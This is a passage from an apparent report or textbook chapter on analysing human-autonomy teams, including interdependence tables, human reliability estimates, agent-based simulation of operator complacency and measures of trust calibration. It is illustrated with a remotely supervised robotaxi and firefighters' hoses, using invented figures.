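Interdependence analysis, which Johnson and five colleagues described in a 2014 paper on "coactive design", examines how team members can help each other. The analyst starts with a list of tasks, such as the bottom level of an HTA, and the abilities each task needs. For each one she records which agents could do it, how reliably, and which others could support them. She then works out what the agents must be able to observe, predict and direct for each combination of agents to succeed. The output is a set of requirements for the algorithms as well as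 the screens.

Johnson and Vera distinguish required interdependence, which the work cannot proceed without, from opportunistic interdependence, which improves it. The taxi depends on the operator in the required sense because it cannot move without the operator's approval. A passenger who mentions a hose provides opportunistic help. Analysts easily miss such help because the task tree is complete without it.

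This is the row for task 2.2 in the taxi's tree, turned on its side to make it easier to read:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Locate vehicles, people and obstacles |
| Abilities needed | See the whole lane as it is now; recognise a flat hose |
| Who can do it | The operator, but unreliably, because her images are late. The software can do it for vehicles and people, but not for hoses |
| Who can support | The software can mark any part of the road that has changed since the last image. The passenger can look out of the window. The fire officer knows where the hose is |
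| Must observe | The operator: the age of each image and the areas that the camera cannot see. The software: whether she is attending to this taxi |
| Must predict | The operator: whether the taxi will stay still while she looks. The fire officer: whether it is about to move |
| Must direct | The operator: hold the taxi; ask the passenger to look. The fire officer: stop the taxi |

The most useful entry describes how the software can support the operator. The software cannot recognise a hose, but it can compare two images and mark a dark strip that was not there before, and the operator can then decide what the strip is. A designer who asks only who can do the task would leave hoses entirely to the operator.

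Filling in the row takes judgement, and the analyst can get the abilities wrong. Johnson and Vera support the general approach with cases such as the US Navy's littoral combat ship, whose automation allowed a crew about a third the size of a frigate's. Crews needed 18 months of training instead of six, and the ship could achieve only about a third as many mission goals. Johnson and Vera blame requirements that left people out of the system. The case is a good reason to examine interdependence early, but it does not test whether designers who use the table notice more than those who don't.

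### Adding probabilities

Suppose smoke leads the taxi's software to propose a path through the firefighters' working area on one call in 1,000 (all figures here are invented). The operator normally approves one bad path in 20, but smoke also obscures her images, and in smoke she approves half of the bad paths. The taxi therefore enters the working area on one call in 2,000. If we assumed the two errors were independent, we would estimate one call in 20,000. A company with 10,000 such calls a year would then expect one accident every two years, when it would actually have five a year.

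Human reliability analysis can produce such estimates. The analyst takes a basic probability of error for each task and adjusts it for performance shaping factors such as smoke, time pressure or a poor display. A probabilistic risk assessment then combines the results with equipment failures to estimate how often accidents will occur. Unlike STPA, this helps a company decide which of fifty remedies to pay for first.

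*Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving Systems*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, lays the foundations for analyzing people and automated vehicles together. It builds on a model of how a crew takes in information, decides and acts, and it examines the factors that affect both the machine's performance and the person's. Its three case studies cover drivers who use assistance features, handovers between a driver and a self-driving car, and remote operators who supervise fleets.

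The dissertation tests its model of the driver and the car on people in a driving simulator, a kind of test that most of the methods in this field have not had. But the experiments concerned cars that may ask their driver to take over, so they provide little evidence about a remote operator who handles several taxis and sees delayed images. Leveson's objection to estimating probabilities for new systems also applies here.

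### Adding time

A probability is usually an average, which hides gradual change. The conference panel *New Frontiers in Human-Agent Team Modeling and Evaluation* (2025) started from the view that traditional ways of evaluating human-AI teams no longer capture how complex and changeable their interactions are.

Agent-based simulation is one way to study change. The analyst writes rules for each person and machine, runs them step by step, and records the combined result. Suppose a new operator checks every proposed path at first, but each uneventful call makes her 1% less likely to check the next path. After *n* such calls, her chance of checking is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 100 calls and 13% after 200.

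A calculator is enough for that, but a simulation becomes useful when the rules affect each other. For example, an operator who checks less answers faster, so the dispatcher gives her more taxis, which leaves her even less time to check. A near miss may make her careful again for a while. Because the result depends on when the near misses happen, the analyst runs the simulation thousands of times and looks at the range of outcomes. The analyst can then test a remedy, such as a cap on the number of taxis per operator, without endangering anyone.

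The results depend heavily on rules that may be guesses. If each uneventful call reduced checking by 0.1% instead of 1%, the operator would still check 82% of paths after 200 calls. An analyst can get almost any outcome by choosing this figure, so she needs measurements of real operators before anyone relies on her results.

### Measuring trust and performance

In an experiment with a working prototype, researchers could measure whether an operator's trust is well judged by showing her 100 good paths and 20 bad ones. Suppose she approves 95 of the good paths and 12 of the bad ones. After the designers add a display of each image's age, a similar operator approves 93 good paths and 4 bad ones, so she is better at telling them apart than the first operator. If she had instead approved 60 good paths and 4 bad ones, she would only be more suspicious. A questionnaire about how much she trusts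 the software could not distinguish these two results.

The Eurocontrol paper reports two simulations of a lightning strike in which airline pilots used the assistant for sudden shocks. The assistant detects a pilot's shock from signs such as heart rate, then highlights the instrument the pilot should look at next. It helped pilots regain control quickly, according to the paper, which gives no figures. The paper also summarises an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people worked with an AI teammate. Knowing that the teammate was an AI improved the team's performance, but being told that it was human did not.

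People can also use a system in ways its designers did not expect. Air traffic controllers who worked with the third prototype, which suggests the order in which aircraft should use a runway, said they would probably use it when they were busy and otherwise do the job themselves, partly to keep up their skills. An analyst who assumed that the assistant was always on would have missed how the controllers work without it for much of the day.

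Experiments are limited in what they can show about rare failures. In the example above, one path in six is bad, so the operator soon learns to be alert. In service, where one path in 1,000 might be bad, she could work for weeks without seeing one. The Eurocontrol paper suggests simulations that last for months, which would give complacency time to develop. These would be expensive, because each one would occupy trained pilots or controllers for most of that time.

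### Software that changes before the analysis does

All these methods require the analyst to say what the AI system can do. Suppose the taxi company updates its software every two weeks, and one update lets the software recognise flat hoses. The row for task 2.2 is now wrong, because it lists the software as unable to find them. The operators soon notice that the software marks hoses, and they stop looking. In clear air the software finds nearly all the hoses, so the team does better than before. In smoke it finds half, whereas the operators used to find 70%, so the team does worse where firefighters are most likely to be working.

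The company could discover this by collecting data, but it may not have time. To be 95% confident that the software proposes a bad path on fewer than one call in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 consecutive calls without a bad path. At 100 calls a day, this takes 30 days, and the company will have replaced the software twice by then. During a three-month simulation, it would replace the software about six times.

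The Eurocontrol paper warns that aviation's traditional approach of basing requirements on experience with pilots, controllers and accidents will struggle to keep up with AI. An analysis stays valid for longer if it includes little about the software. The first three parts of cognitive work analysis would stay valid after most updates because they do not specify who does the work, and STPA's list of hazards would for a similar reason. Interdependence tables, error probabilities and the rules of a simulation need revision whenever the software's abilities change. With a machine-learning system, the company may not know which updates have changed those abilities until the system does something an operator did not expect.
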